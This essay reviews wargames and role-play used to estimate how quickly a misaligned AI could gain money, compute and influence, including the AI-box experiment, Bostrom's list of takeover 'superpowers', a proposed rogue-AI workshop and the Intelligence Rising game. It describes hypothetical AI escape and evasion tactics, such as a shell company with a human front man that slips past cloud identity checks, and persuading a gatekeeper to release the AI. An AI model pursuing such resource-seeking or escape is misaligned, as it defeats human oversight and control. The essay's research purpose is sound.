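# Wargames and red-team exercises for forecasting how fast an AI system could gain resources and influence

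## What these exercises are and what they try to estimate

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions for opposing parties, and the consequences of each decision affect the ones that follow. Prussian officers gave the method its modern form in the 1820s, and armies have used it since to train commanders and test plans. More recently, researchers and government officials have used wargames and looser kinds of role-play to think about advanced AI. Some of these exercises concern a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The outcome of concern is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or contain the system.

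An AI system starts out owning nothing. To do much in the world against people's wishes, it would probably need money, computing power ("compute") and people who work for it or listen to it. These exercises try to estimate how long an AI system would take to gain a given level of these resources if it tried, and what would slow it down. The timing matters because a government with two years to notice and respond can make very different plans from one with two weeks.

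### Why past data cannot settle it

People usually estimate how fast something will happen from earlier cases, but there are none here because no AI system has built up a great fortune, or a large share of the world's compute, for its own ends.

Forecasters have a similar problem with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can check a forecaster's record on an event that has not happened, and that a good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. There is no evidence on whether the judgement of AI researchers, who know the technology, should count for more than that of practised forecasters.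 These problems apply at least as strongly to an AI system's gains in money and influence, where people have made fewer forecasts and rarely agree on what they are forecasting.

Forecasters often discuss speed in terms of "takeoff", for which Sarma and colleagues give two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task), with "fast" meaning minutes to days and "slow" meaning decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it by economic growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Neither definition measures what one AI system controls, since a system could become superhuman inside a laboratory in a month without controlling any money.

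People disagree just as much about what would hold such a system back. Those who expect AI to spread slowly cite regulation, legal liability, slow-moving large organisations, and the time needed to build factories and robots. They also note that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades. Those who expect a rapid spread answer that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a capable enough system could help remove the obstacles to its own adoption. But both sides draw on products that companies wanted to sell and customers wanted to buy. A misaligned AI gathering resources in secret would not wait for regulatory approval, but banks, police and rival AI systems would work against it once somebody noticed. It is hard to say whether, overall, these differences would make it gain resources faster or slower.

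How fast an AI gains resources and influence depends on how people respond to it, and their responses depend on what they have seen so far. A trend line leaves out these responses, but a wargame includes them through role-play. One player has to decide whether a bank freezes the AI's account, and another has to decide what the AI does next. The economist Thomas Schelling, who designed nuclear crisis games for the Kennedy administration, remarked that no one, however rigorous, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him." An opposing player can think of some of the things a forecaster would miss.

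### One move, from decision to ruling

In an invented example, each turn stands for three months, and one player acts as an AI system that starts the turn with $2 million. The player announces that the AI will set up a shell company, hire a man to front it, rent AI chips from a cloud provider, and run copies of itself on them as freelance programmers. A second player, who speaks for the cloud provider, replies that the provider checks the identity of every large new customer.

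An umpire decides whether the move works. The umpire can be a person, a rule, a die roll or a computer model, and here it is a person. She thinks the hired man will probably pass the check, so she puts the chance of success at 60 percent and rolls a ten-sided die, where one to six means success. She rolls a four. She rules that the business doubles the AI's money to $4 million, but that the identity check leaves a record for the provider to follow up, which gives the AI's player a trail to hide. The facilitator, who runs the session, announces the result and opens the next turn. In a small exercise, the same person often serves as both umpire and facilitator.

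That last step makes the exercise a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines wargames as representations of conflict or competition in which people make decisions "and respond to the consequences of those decisions". The handbook lists several ways to reach a ruling. An expert can decide, as above, or the players can argue and agree on a likely result. A simulation can also calculate the result, or the designers can write it into the rules beforehand. The method matters a good deal for any estimate of speed, since the same move could double the AI's money under one umpire and get the AI caught under another.

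In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scenario, with or without opposing sides. In a tabletop version of the example, the facilitator might tell a group of officials that an AI system has $4 million and a shell company, and ask what they would do. There might be nobody playing the AI and nobody ruling on whether the officials' plan succeeds. Wargamers disagree about whether to call this a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation includes facilitated discussions as the loosest type. Yuna Huh Wong, in RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), is stricter. She asks whether at least two opposing sides have an equal opportunity to affect the outcome, and whether participants speak in role or comment from outside it as experts. The less they speak in role, the closer the event comes to planning or an expert panel, which she doesn't object to but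 treats as different tools.

A red team is a group told to think and act as the adversary, usually the AI system seeking power in these exercises. The term has other uses. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses "red teaming" for a range of critical-thinking techniques for improving someone else's decision, and AI companies use it for attempts to provoke bad behaviour from their own models.

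### Resources and influence

Resources are the money, compute, and equipment an AI system could use, and the people it has hired or persuaded to act for it. Most of these are easy to count in principle. An exercise can estimate when the AI first holds $1 billion, or when it first controls 1 percent of the world's compute. If an AI system doubles its chips while the world's supply also doubles, its computing power doubles but its share stays the same. The share matters more for whether the system can outcompete everyone else, though what it can run depends more on the absolute amount.

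Influence is the power to change what people and institutions decide, and it is much harder to measure. Counting the officials who rely on the AI's advice would overstate its influence, because the count would include officials who would have made the same decisions without it. A better measure would be how often the advice changes a decision, which requires estimating what the official would have decided otherwise. Another is the share of an organisation's important decisions that people leave entirely to AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is about the handover of research and high-level decisions to AI agents inside AI companies, where someone with access could count these decisions.

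An AI could use money to buy influence, such as by hiring lobbyists, and use influence to get money, such as by recommending its own budget as a trusted adviser. Umpires need some exchange rate between the two, but there is little evidence for any particular rate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* acknowledges that wargames' representation of influence varies more in quality than their representation of physical combat. An exercise might therefore work out fairly carefully how an AI earned its first $10 million but decide with one guess whether a minister came to trust it, and a single score for "power" would hide that difference.

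### Where the speed comes from

If an exercise ends with the AI in control of a billion dollars after two years, anyone quoting the two-year figure should first ask where it came from.

In some exercises, the pace of the AI's gains is an assumption that the designers fix in advance through the scenario or the rules. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for instance, AI agents are spreading through the world's digital systems by the second turn, one week after the first, whatever the participants have recommended. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find out what officials would want in such a crisis, but it provides no evidence that a week is realistic.

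In other exercises the pace depends on the umpire's rulings. Take the invented move again, and suppose that the AI's player repeats it every turn, that each success doubles the money, and that each failure leaves it unchanged. To get from $2 million to about $2 billion takes ten doublings. If p is the chance of success and each turn stands for three months, then on average:

time needed = (10 ÷ p) × 3 months

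With the umpire's estimate of 60 percent, the AI needs 50 months. An umpire who thought the chance was 90 percent would get about 33 months, and one who thought it was 30 percent would get 100. The players do the same things in each case, so the threefold range comes entirely from the umpire's opinion about shell companies, which one could have learned more easily by asking her. The rules also allow at most one doubling per turn, so no AI system in this game can reach $2 billion in under 30 months, however well someone plays it.

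The UK Ministry of Defence warns of a version of this danger, in which umpires become a "dominant player" in games that are supposed to be about the players' decisions.

Speed is a result of the exercise when the players' actions determine the pace, which can then differ from run to run. For example, the AI's player may find a quicker route, or the cloud provider's player may share a warning with other companies and shut the route down. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, the crossing took 34 days because of a shortage of transports, with only 22 vessels in operation by the tenth day.

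Grierson's staff could find out how many ships there were, but an umpire in an AI exercise has no comparable list of how many banks would open an account for a shell company, or how long a cloud provider would take to become suspicious. The speed an exercise produces therefore still depends on assumptions, though smaller ones about individual steps. One can at least check how much these assumptions matter by giving the same moves to a different umpire. If the time changes a lot, it mostly reflected the first umpire's beliefs. If new players play under the same umpire and rules, any change beyond the luck of the dice reflects their decisions.

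### Exploring, training and forecasting

People run these exercises for at least three reasons: to explore what could happen, to train the participants, or to forecast what will happen and when. An exercise that is excellent for one purpose can be useless for another.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND's account of its own AI exercises, describes gaming as a way to explore how the parts of a policy problem affect one another when nobody knows this in advance, or when it is unclear which factors matter. The exercises are meant to show what participants need to know in a crisis, which capabilities they wish they had, and which plans somebody should write beforehand. None of these questions is about how fast an AI system would gain power. In a 2025 RAND newsletter, Girven describes the same family of exercises as a way to rehearse crisis response. That is closer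 to training than to exploration, though one format can serve both purposes tolerably well.

These exercises are much less suited to forecasting than to training or exploration. In a training exercise, the people in charge may raise or lower the level of threat to keep the players challenged. If the AI failed to get its first bank account, the officials would have little to practice, so designers make sure that it succeeds. Counting how often the AI escapes across twenty such sessions would therefore show only what the designers thought made a good session. Exploratory exercises distort the frequencies differently, because they encourage strange moves that nobody had considered, while a forecast needs such moves to occur about as rarely as they would in reality.

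Professional wargamers mostly say openly that games are not forecasting tools. NATO Allied Command Transformation states that wargames "are not predictive", and the UK Ministry of Defence holds that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. The Ministry adds that a wargame is unlikely to be the right tool for anyone who needs a number. In *How Can the Coast Guard Use Gaming?*, Tingstad, Wong and Savitz (2020) list six functions that games could serve for the US Coast Guard, including concept development, training and diplomatic exchange, but not forecasting.

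One reason for the caution is that the same players can play the same game twice and get different results, for reasons that are hard to untangle, as Wong points out in her RAND commentary. This alone does not seem fatal, since repeated runs can show how often each result occurs, as repeated rolls do for a die. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that multiple games, with different players or starting conditions, allow firmer conclusions. But each run takes several experts about a day, so most exercises have only a few. Even a thousand runs would show only how often something happens in the game. Linking that to how often it would happen in the world requires separate evidence, from cases where role-play came before a real event. In *Gaming*, a RAND paper on games as forecasting tools, Brewer (1974) considered their potential unrealised and listed validation methods among the matters still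 to work out.

Researchers could use a wargame about AI to find questions, such as whether cloud providers would catch the hired man, and use other methods to estimate the probabilities. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, similarly pairs scenario planning with crowd forecasting, in which many people put probabilities on precise questions. Planners then revisit their assumptions when the answers surprise them.

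*Wargaming AGI Development*, an online forum post, called for wargames specifically about when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would take off. A commenter objected that the subject was too speculative for a game to produce anything useful. The author largely agreed, and accepted that such games would have no predictive power at this stage. But the author still hoped they would provide concrete situations to test people's theories against, and show how several factors interact when most discussions considered them one at a time.

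## Early proposals for people to play the part of the AI

### Talking a way out of the box

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to play the part of a superintelligent AI in what he called the AI-box experiment. He kept meeting people who thought developers could easily keep a very capable AI safe by sealing it in a computer that could only exchange text with them, and letting it out only once they were convinced it was harmless. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would talk its developers into releasing it. The people he met replied that nothing anybody typed could make them do that, and no such AI existed to test the claim.

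One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who has sole authority to release it. They talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. The AI's player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does obtaining something a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as limited internet access. The AI's player can promise or threaten anything within the story, but can't offer real money or favours. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Afterwards the players announce who won and keep everything else secret, unless both agree to publish.

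Yudkowsky played the AI in five games, winning the first three and losing the last two. Nathan Russell released him in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, though Yudkowsky would have owed them $10 and $20 respectively if they had refused. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* covers the other three games. By then people were offering to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. He stopped after the two losses because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

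Five games are far too few to estimate a success rate. Three wins would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the games had been independent attempts at the same task, which they weren't. The results are also weak evidence that higher stakes made the gatekeepers firmer. If the stakes had no effect and the three wins fell at random among the five games, both of the low-stakes games would still be wins three times in ten.

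Yudkowsky (2002) explained on a mailing list that July that he wanted to show that people were wrong when they said they couldn't imagine any argument that would persuade them. He wasn't trying to measure a success rate, since a single release is enough to show this. If a human can persuade a determined gatekeeper in an evening, a much more capable AI presumably could too.

Even a single release is good evidence only if the gatekeeper was determined and gave in to the AI's arguments, and both are hard to check because Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private. He expected readers to decide that the winning argument would never have worked on them, as many probably would. But without a transcript, nobody outside the game can tell which argument worked or how long it took, or rule out that a gatekeeper gave in for reasons a real one wouldn't have, such as wanting to draw attention to the dangers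 of AI. Yudkowsky has said that he bribed no one and used no special trick, and he described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Hal Finney (2002), a reader of the same mailing list, wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game. This would have tested the gatekeeper's commitment without revealing the winning argument, and Yudkowsky added the idea to his page of rules. The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises a more general doubt by noting that prison guards rarely let prisoners go, even prisoners cleverer than they are. A guard who does so loses a job and perhaps goes to prison, while Russell gave up $10. The comparison suggests that the games overstate how easily a person would give in when the consequences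 were real, though it doesn't show that the games were faked.

Other people have since played, with mixed results. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, a player called Tuxedage reported winning once, then losing two more games he played to find out whether the win had been skill or luck. Researchers studying persuasion in general no longer need a person to play the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that real AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters did, in experiments with control groups and a total of 18,978 conversations.

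The box games provide almost no evidence about speed, partly because the rules skip over delays. A gatekeeper who wants a week to think is told that a week has passed, and the conversation continues. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the players assume that the AI has supplied one. The AI's player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI, and so acts as umpire for much of the game. The game ends when the AI is released, at which point it has no money or compute of its own and, at most, one sympathetic human.

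### Whether more intelligence brings more power

Persuasion is one of six abilities that Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
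- social manipulation, to win support, steer people's decisions and escape their control
- hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure, and also to escape control
- technology research, to create surveillance systems and military force
- economic productivity, to earn money

Bostrom calls these "superpowers", and says an AI has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI system could therefore earn several billion dollars, enough to alarm governments, and still be far from having an economic superpower. He also expects some abilities to produce others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. The list is a guide to where power might come from, but it includes no amounts or dates, so an exercise designer would have to supply both.

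In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that much more intelligence would bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom had written that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom had also compared a superintelligence's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains but do not run the lives of mice.

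Rob Bensinger replied to Davis in 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports Yudkowsky's work. He objected that Bostrom never claimed that more intelligence always brings proportionately more power. Davis had written that running a machine faster only saves time. Bensinger's main argument was that saving time was what worried Bostrom, since a community of AI scientists thinking a million times faster than humans could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

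How much an AI gains from thinking faster depends on what else it has to wait for. Suppose that setting up a business takes 10 days of planning and 20 days of waiting for a bank, a supplier and a landlord. Thinking a million times faster cuts the planning to almost nothing but doesn't shorten the waiting, so the job takes about 20 days instead of 30. That makes the AI 1.5 times as fast as a person, although it could run many such businesses at once or look for a plan with less waiting. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it might limit the AI more than its speed of thought.

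Davis returned to the question in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He said a genius from 2019 who arrived in a Neolithic village would still be at the villagers' mercy, because they could kill him however much he knew. Bensinger had earlier imagined someone who travelled a thousand years into the past and could conceivably gain dominant wealth and power. But Bensinger's traveller could bring any modern technology he wanted, while Davis's genius seems to arrive with only his knowledge. Both outcomes seem plausible, and together they suggest that starting resources matter a lot, perhaps as much as intelligence.

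### Listing the routes

In 2014 Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser wrote a short *Project guide* for anyone willing to study particular routes to AI influence rather than argue about intelligence in general. They wanted a list of concrete ways in which an AI could gain influence over world affairs, assuming that it outperformed humans in every economic role that depends on thinking.

The researcher would first collect ideas by thinking, asking people who had already considered the question, requesting suggestions online, and looking to fiction. The researcher would then investigate how plausible each idea was and work out some of the details. Before publishing, the researcher would check for anything hazardous, such as a method that was destructive, not obvious, and feasible without a superintelligence. The researcher would write an academic-style summary of each remaining route, with any general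 lessons. Grace and Muehlhauser wrote that they had no strong reasons to think these were the best methods.

They hoped that knowing the routes would help people block them through surveillance or better security. A list without dates can be enough for that purpose. They cite the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who described how a program might leak information it was supposed to keep confined, a couple of decades before anyone detected such an abuse in practice.

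Turning the list into an estimate of speed would take much more work, because someone would have to estimate how much the AI could gain by each route, how long that would take, and how often it would fail. If the fastest route on the list takes 18 months and the researcher has missed one that takes six, the estimate is three times too long. The hazard check makes this problem worse because it removes some of the routes that a less capable AI could use, and so perhaps the earliest ones, from the published list. The estimate could also be too short, because a route that looks quick on paper may fail the first time a bank asks a difficult question.

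### Acting the routes out

Ryan Blough's 2022 post *Wargaming AGI Development* was mostly about how several factors would interact. Blough based his proposed game on a military one in which six student teams chose from about 75 investments before fighting a war. The American team spent heavily on quantum computing and got nothing for it. Blough wanted more investment and diplomacy and less fighting. Military budgets would become the funding of AI organisations, and military forces would become researchers. Regulation and secrecy would also affect play. He also wanted to represent the "alignment" of researchers, organisations and governments, but he knew of no military example to copy and called it the hardest thing in the game.

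Nobody in this sketch clearly plays the AI, since Blough thought that fighting it was beside the point. The design would be more useful for studying the race to build advanced AI than what the AI did afterwards. The results would also depend heavily on the bonuses in the rules. When asked what quantum computing did in the student game, Blough guessed that it gave fixed advantages, such as 25 percent more computing power. A bonus like that for an AI breakthrough would be an assumption about speed, and he wanted designers to vary such assumptions. They could do this as in the military games he admired, where one group plays with current capabilities and another with new ones, and the designers compare the results.

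Another forum proposal would have a team of experts play a rogue AI in a real workshop, where they would try to survive, gather resources and build self-sustaining industry. They could use existing AI systems, earn money and buy equipment online. Volunteers could stand in for robots, and the team could simulate break-ins on computers whose owners had agreed. They could not use technologies that might not work, such as nanobots or almost perfectly efficient solar panels. The easiest version starts in an automated warehouse with its own data centre, solar panels and plenty of electronics, and the hardest in a basement with a computer, some tools and a few hobby robots.

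The exercise would measure what an AI needs at the start to survive and expand, and how conspicuous it would be while doing so. It could also measure how long this takes. Suppose the warehouse team has a self-sustaining workshop after 14 months. An AI at least as capable as the team, with the same equipment and obstacles, could then do it in 14 months or less, and might need only a few weeks. This is not a forecast, because it leaves open whether any AI will be in that position, whether it will try, and whether someone will stop it. If the team failed, the exercise would set no upper limit on the time, since a more capable AI might still succeed.

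The bound also holds only if the team has no advantages that the AI would lack, but under the proposal it has some. Volunteers have human hands, and the proposal may be generous in allowing robots that handle tools as well as people do. The experts have legal identities and bank accounts. No police force is looking for them, and a simulated break-in may succeed where a real one would set off an alarm. Each of these advantages could make 14 months too short. Organisers could remove some of them, for instance by having investigators try to distinguish the workshop's purchases and electricity use from those of ordinary businesses.

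Comparisons between starting points would probably be more reliable than any single team's time. If the warehouse team took 14 months and an equally skilled basement team took 40, the gap would give some idea of how much the equipment helped, because both teams would share most of their unrealistic advantages. Researchers would need several teams at each starting point to separate the effect of the equipment from that of the players' skill.

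Nobody appears to have run the exercise. It would require a group of experts to spend months in a funded workshop, whereas most role-play about AI takes a day or less. Researchers have instead tested real AI systems on some of the tasks that need only a computer, such as earning money and obtaining computing power.

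## Intelligence Rising: a game about the race to build advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Nobody plays an AI system, so the game can't show how one would gather money or influence for itself. Facilitators had run the game about 50 times by April 2024, according to the *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that owns it. Three facilitators have published what they learned from 43 games. Those games are mostly about the people who would build an advanced AI system and decide when it was safe to use.

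### From free-form role-play to fixed rules

The game grew out of a three-person role-play about the future of AI that Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) joined at Oxford in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*. From 2018, Avin worked with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher to develop the idea into a game for larger groups. The game had almost no rules at first.

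Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, report more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the free-form version, players took roles such as presidents, generals and company heads, and could attempt anything they had time for. A game usually lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The facilitator decided what each move achieved, sometimes using random numbers. The designers suggested that about one move in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening, so that players could explore unlikely events without filling the game with them.

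In one of these games, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with 17.1 percent unemployment, a mostly contented public supported by a universal basic income, and China about to settle 10,000 people on Mars. There were also reports that somebody had built AGI, and sources in the story were 25 to 75 percent confident that it was safe. The facilitator had decided how fast the technology advanced, so the arrival of AGI by 2035 mostly reflects the facilitator's choices.

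Avin and colleagues struggled to find patterns across games that had so little in common. In September 2019, they and other researchers met for a five-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote a version with fixed teams, resources and technologies. They revised it in early 2020, moved it online that spring because of the pandemic, and returned to in-person games in 2022. The designers call the game a tabletop exercise and use it mainly for teaching. It is also a wargame, since opposing teams face the consequences of their earlier moves.

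### How a turn works

The standard game has four teams, usually the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power (mainly military), soft power (persuasion and law-making), cyber power and budget. It also has an AI "talent" score, which stands for researchers and, in the later version, data and compute as well. A turn takes about half an hour to play and represents two years.

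The teams begin by negotiating. Each then chooses two moves, at least one of which must be public, and assigns its talent to research projects, which it can also keep secret. The moves can be almost anything, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or opening a laboratory abroad. A government that uses one move to win an election has only one left that turn. No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the moves together, handling the secret ones in private.

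According to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator rolls one six-sided die for each unit of talent a team assigns to a research project and counts each five or six as a success. If one success is enough, the project has a 33 percent chance of succeeding with one unit of talent, 70 percent with three, and 91 percent with six.

New technologies make the team that develops them stronger. On the sample cards, a general language model adds one unit of talent, a text-completion product adds one point of budget, and automated propaganda adds one point of soft power. Fixing how much each technology adds makes the game easy to play, but there is little reason to think that propaganda and a commercial product are worth the same number of points.

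The technologies form a tree with four levels. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. The fourth level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, whose effects they compare to those of farming or the steam engine. It can be either AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals on its own, or comprehensive AI services, a large collection of more specialised systems.

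A team wins if it develops either form safely, or if it leads every other team by three points in one of its four scores for a full turn. Everybody loses if a team develops transformative AI without enough safety measures, or if global stability falls to zero.

### A game that ended in war

In one online game, which the facilitator and players later wrote up, the US team spent about six years of game time negotiating a deal to stop most research into more capable AI. Under the "Singapore Agreement", the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and everyone would share safety research. But the agreement didn't bind companies that no player controlled, and the facilitator had them continue their research.

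Meanwhile, China's player was using secret moves to build up cyber power. When the US team asked him to post a revised draft of the agreement quickly, he left out the line committing China to hack no one and give up a point of cyber power, and the US team signed without noticing.

China was soon close to a winning lead. To keep the game going, the US team told Alphabet that it would ignore any research into autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement forbade. Alphabet's player saw a better opportunity. His company had the most talent and had done the most safety research, so he reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet. He put his talent into human-level decision-making, one step short of AGI. He wanted to do this secretly but didn't understand how secret moves worked, so he did it openly.

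The US team had already used both of its moves and could not act. China's player had been considering an anonymous cyberattack, but the facilitator told him in a private call that other countries would accept military force. He spent three points of hard power to attack Alphabet and seven points of cyber power to damage its servers and block an American response. This left Alphabet with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the roll failed. A newly elected US president responded with nuclear weapons. China's coalition still won on cyber power, spent years checking the safety of its own AI services, and deployed them successfully after a final roll of a ten-sided die.

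The facilitator's judgement affected the outcome at two points. His remark about military force turned a hack into an invasion. He also thought afterwards that Alphabet might plausibly have hidden its work and that he should have rolled dice to decide, but the move had caught him off guard. With a different facilitator, or a player who understood the rule on secrecy, the teams might have avoided the war.

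This is a serious problem for estimating how likely such a war is, but less of one for training. One of the US players wrote that he spent the two decisive minutes pulling his hair out, and that he had never really felt before how such a small mistake could end in disaster. Real officials also misunderstand the rules and run out of time.

### What the facilitators remembered

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, is the main study of the game. The journal *Futures* published it in 2025, after a 2024 preprint with the same title. The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. Avin facilitated 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together.

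The evidence is what these three people remembered. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. The facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, who hadn't facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three a summary of their own forms. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how facilitating had changed their own views. Saeri then led a session in which the three grouped their answers on virtual sticky notes and agreed on a label for each group.

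Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Saeri an independent party. He was independent of the games, but he is also one of the study's four authors. Each facilitator sensibly wrote a list before any discussion, which kept the first person to speak from setting the agenda. But the three had compared notes for years as they improved the game, so a pattern they all remembered was weaker evidence than three separate observations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the same people designed the game, ruled on the moves, recalled the results and wrote the paper. Clients paid for roughly half of the games, and the facilitators received a fixed fee for some of those.

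Facilitators can remember things that a transcript would miss, such as a team's mood or the reason a deal collapsed, but their memories are a poor guide to how often something happened. People remember a simulated nuclear war more easily than routine trade talks, and they notice events that fit what they already believe. The study mostly describes frequency with phrases such as "in quite a few games" and "a large minority". These could be roughly right, but nobody can check them for the 26 games without a form. The games with forms may also not be representative of the rest, since facilitators may have been more likely to fill one in after an interesting game.

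### Racing and broken agreements

In games where companies do their research in public, a race between them almost always develops. They recruit each other's researchers and favour projects that will speed up later research. They spend a good deal of time telling governments how important safety is, but put off their own safety work until transformative AI is close, or try to get a government to pay for it. Similarly, Avin and colleagues had noticed by 2020 that in almost every game, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble.

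No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team this choice in almost every game. Many of the players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. If players like these deploy anyway, a company under real commercial pressure might too.

However, the rules push players in the same direction. A team wins by deploying safe AI, so a team that waits may lose to another, and transformative AI often arrives on the final turn, which leaves little time to wait. The stakes are also imaginary. The US player who pulled his hair out wrote that he would rather another team won than everyone lost, but that he had held back from playing that way to keep the game fun and competitive. He asked for a version in which all the teams could win together. Facilitators could test how much the rules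 matter by running some games with a shared win and no fixed end, and seeing whether anyone waits.

Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare, and teams often broke them. In games with a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it is complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity is not. Negotiations that start late tend to fail because the teams run out of time. Games went better when the governments recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns, and agreed on ways to verify compliance. Pausing before anyone reached transformative AI also often helped. This fits with the refusal to delay at the end, because a team has less to lose from a pause when nobody is about to win.

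In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI. Each side was usually a government and its companies. The theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams that had played well for hours often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the game has made them considerably more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, provided an agreement protects the independence of Western countries.

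They observed that China's players generally behaved more consistently than America's and took safety at least as seriously. Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that the race was "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". But the rules require a US election every two turns, decided by dice, which guarantees some of this instability. When the US team tried to nationalise a company, facilitators also required extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or the courts, so nationalisation was predictably easier in China. These rules seem reasonable as descriptions of the two countries, but they mean that the pattern observed in the games partly reflects the designers' own view of Chinese and American politics.

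### Who ends up with the power

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, hold most of the power to steer AI. Their evidence comes largely from outside the game. In 2019 many of the best researchers worked at DeepMind, and their presence attracted others. Later, companies competed for AI chips, and even well-funded start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic formed partnerships with much larger firms.

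The game can't independently confirm this, because it begins with four powerful teams. Facilitators tried adding other actors in the early free-form games. Those with no advanced AI research of their own, and no authority over anyone else's, had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. This gives the four-team design some support, though the facilitators decided how much a campaign group or a smaller country could achieve.

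The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems for governments to clean up, unless governments acted early. Governments mostly failed to do so, which is the informative result. Some officials were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies pursued large-scale automation of jobs or transformative AI itself. When a government did take strong action on safety in the first few turns, its attention sometimes drifted later. The players had only two moves per turn and a few minutes to think, which may make them look less competent than a real government with thousands of staff, but they could also pass a law in half an hour.

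More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn, which the authors call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". I would be wary of reading much into this, since each turn represents two years.

A company that is 18 months ahead of its rivals can lose its whole lead when the facilitator resolves everyone's research together. The facilitator can also announce a breakthrough at an outside laboratory, which lets all the teams catch up at once.

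Players often objected to the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators list this objection among common misconceptions, and suggest that players find such a future hard to imagine even though the East India Company came to dominate in the 1700s. But the players' doubts may have been reasonable, because in the game that ended in war, a government stopped the leading company by force as soon as its plans became public.

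### The players and the missing evaluation

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Those games had 20 to 60 participants each, while the others usually had 8 to 12, from universities, think tanks, student groups, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this made the moves more realistic, and it probably helped with the technical side.

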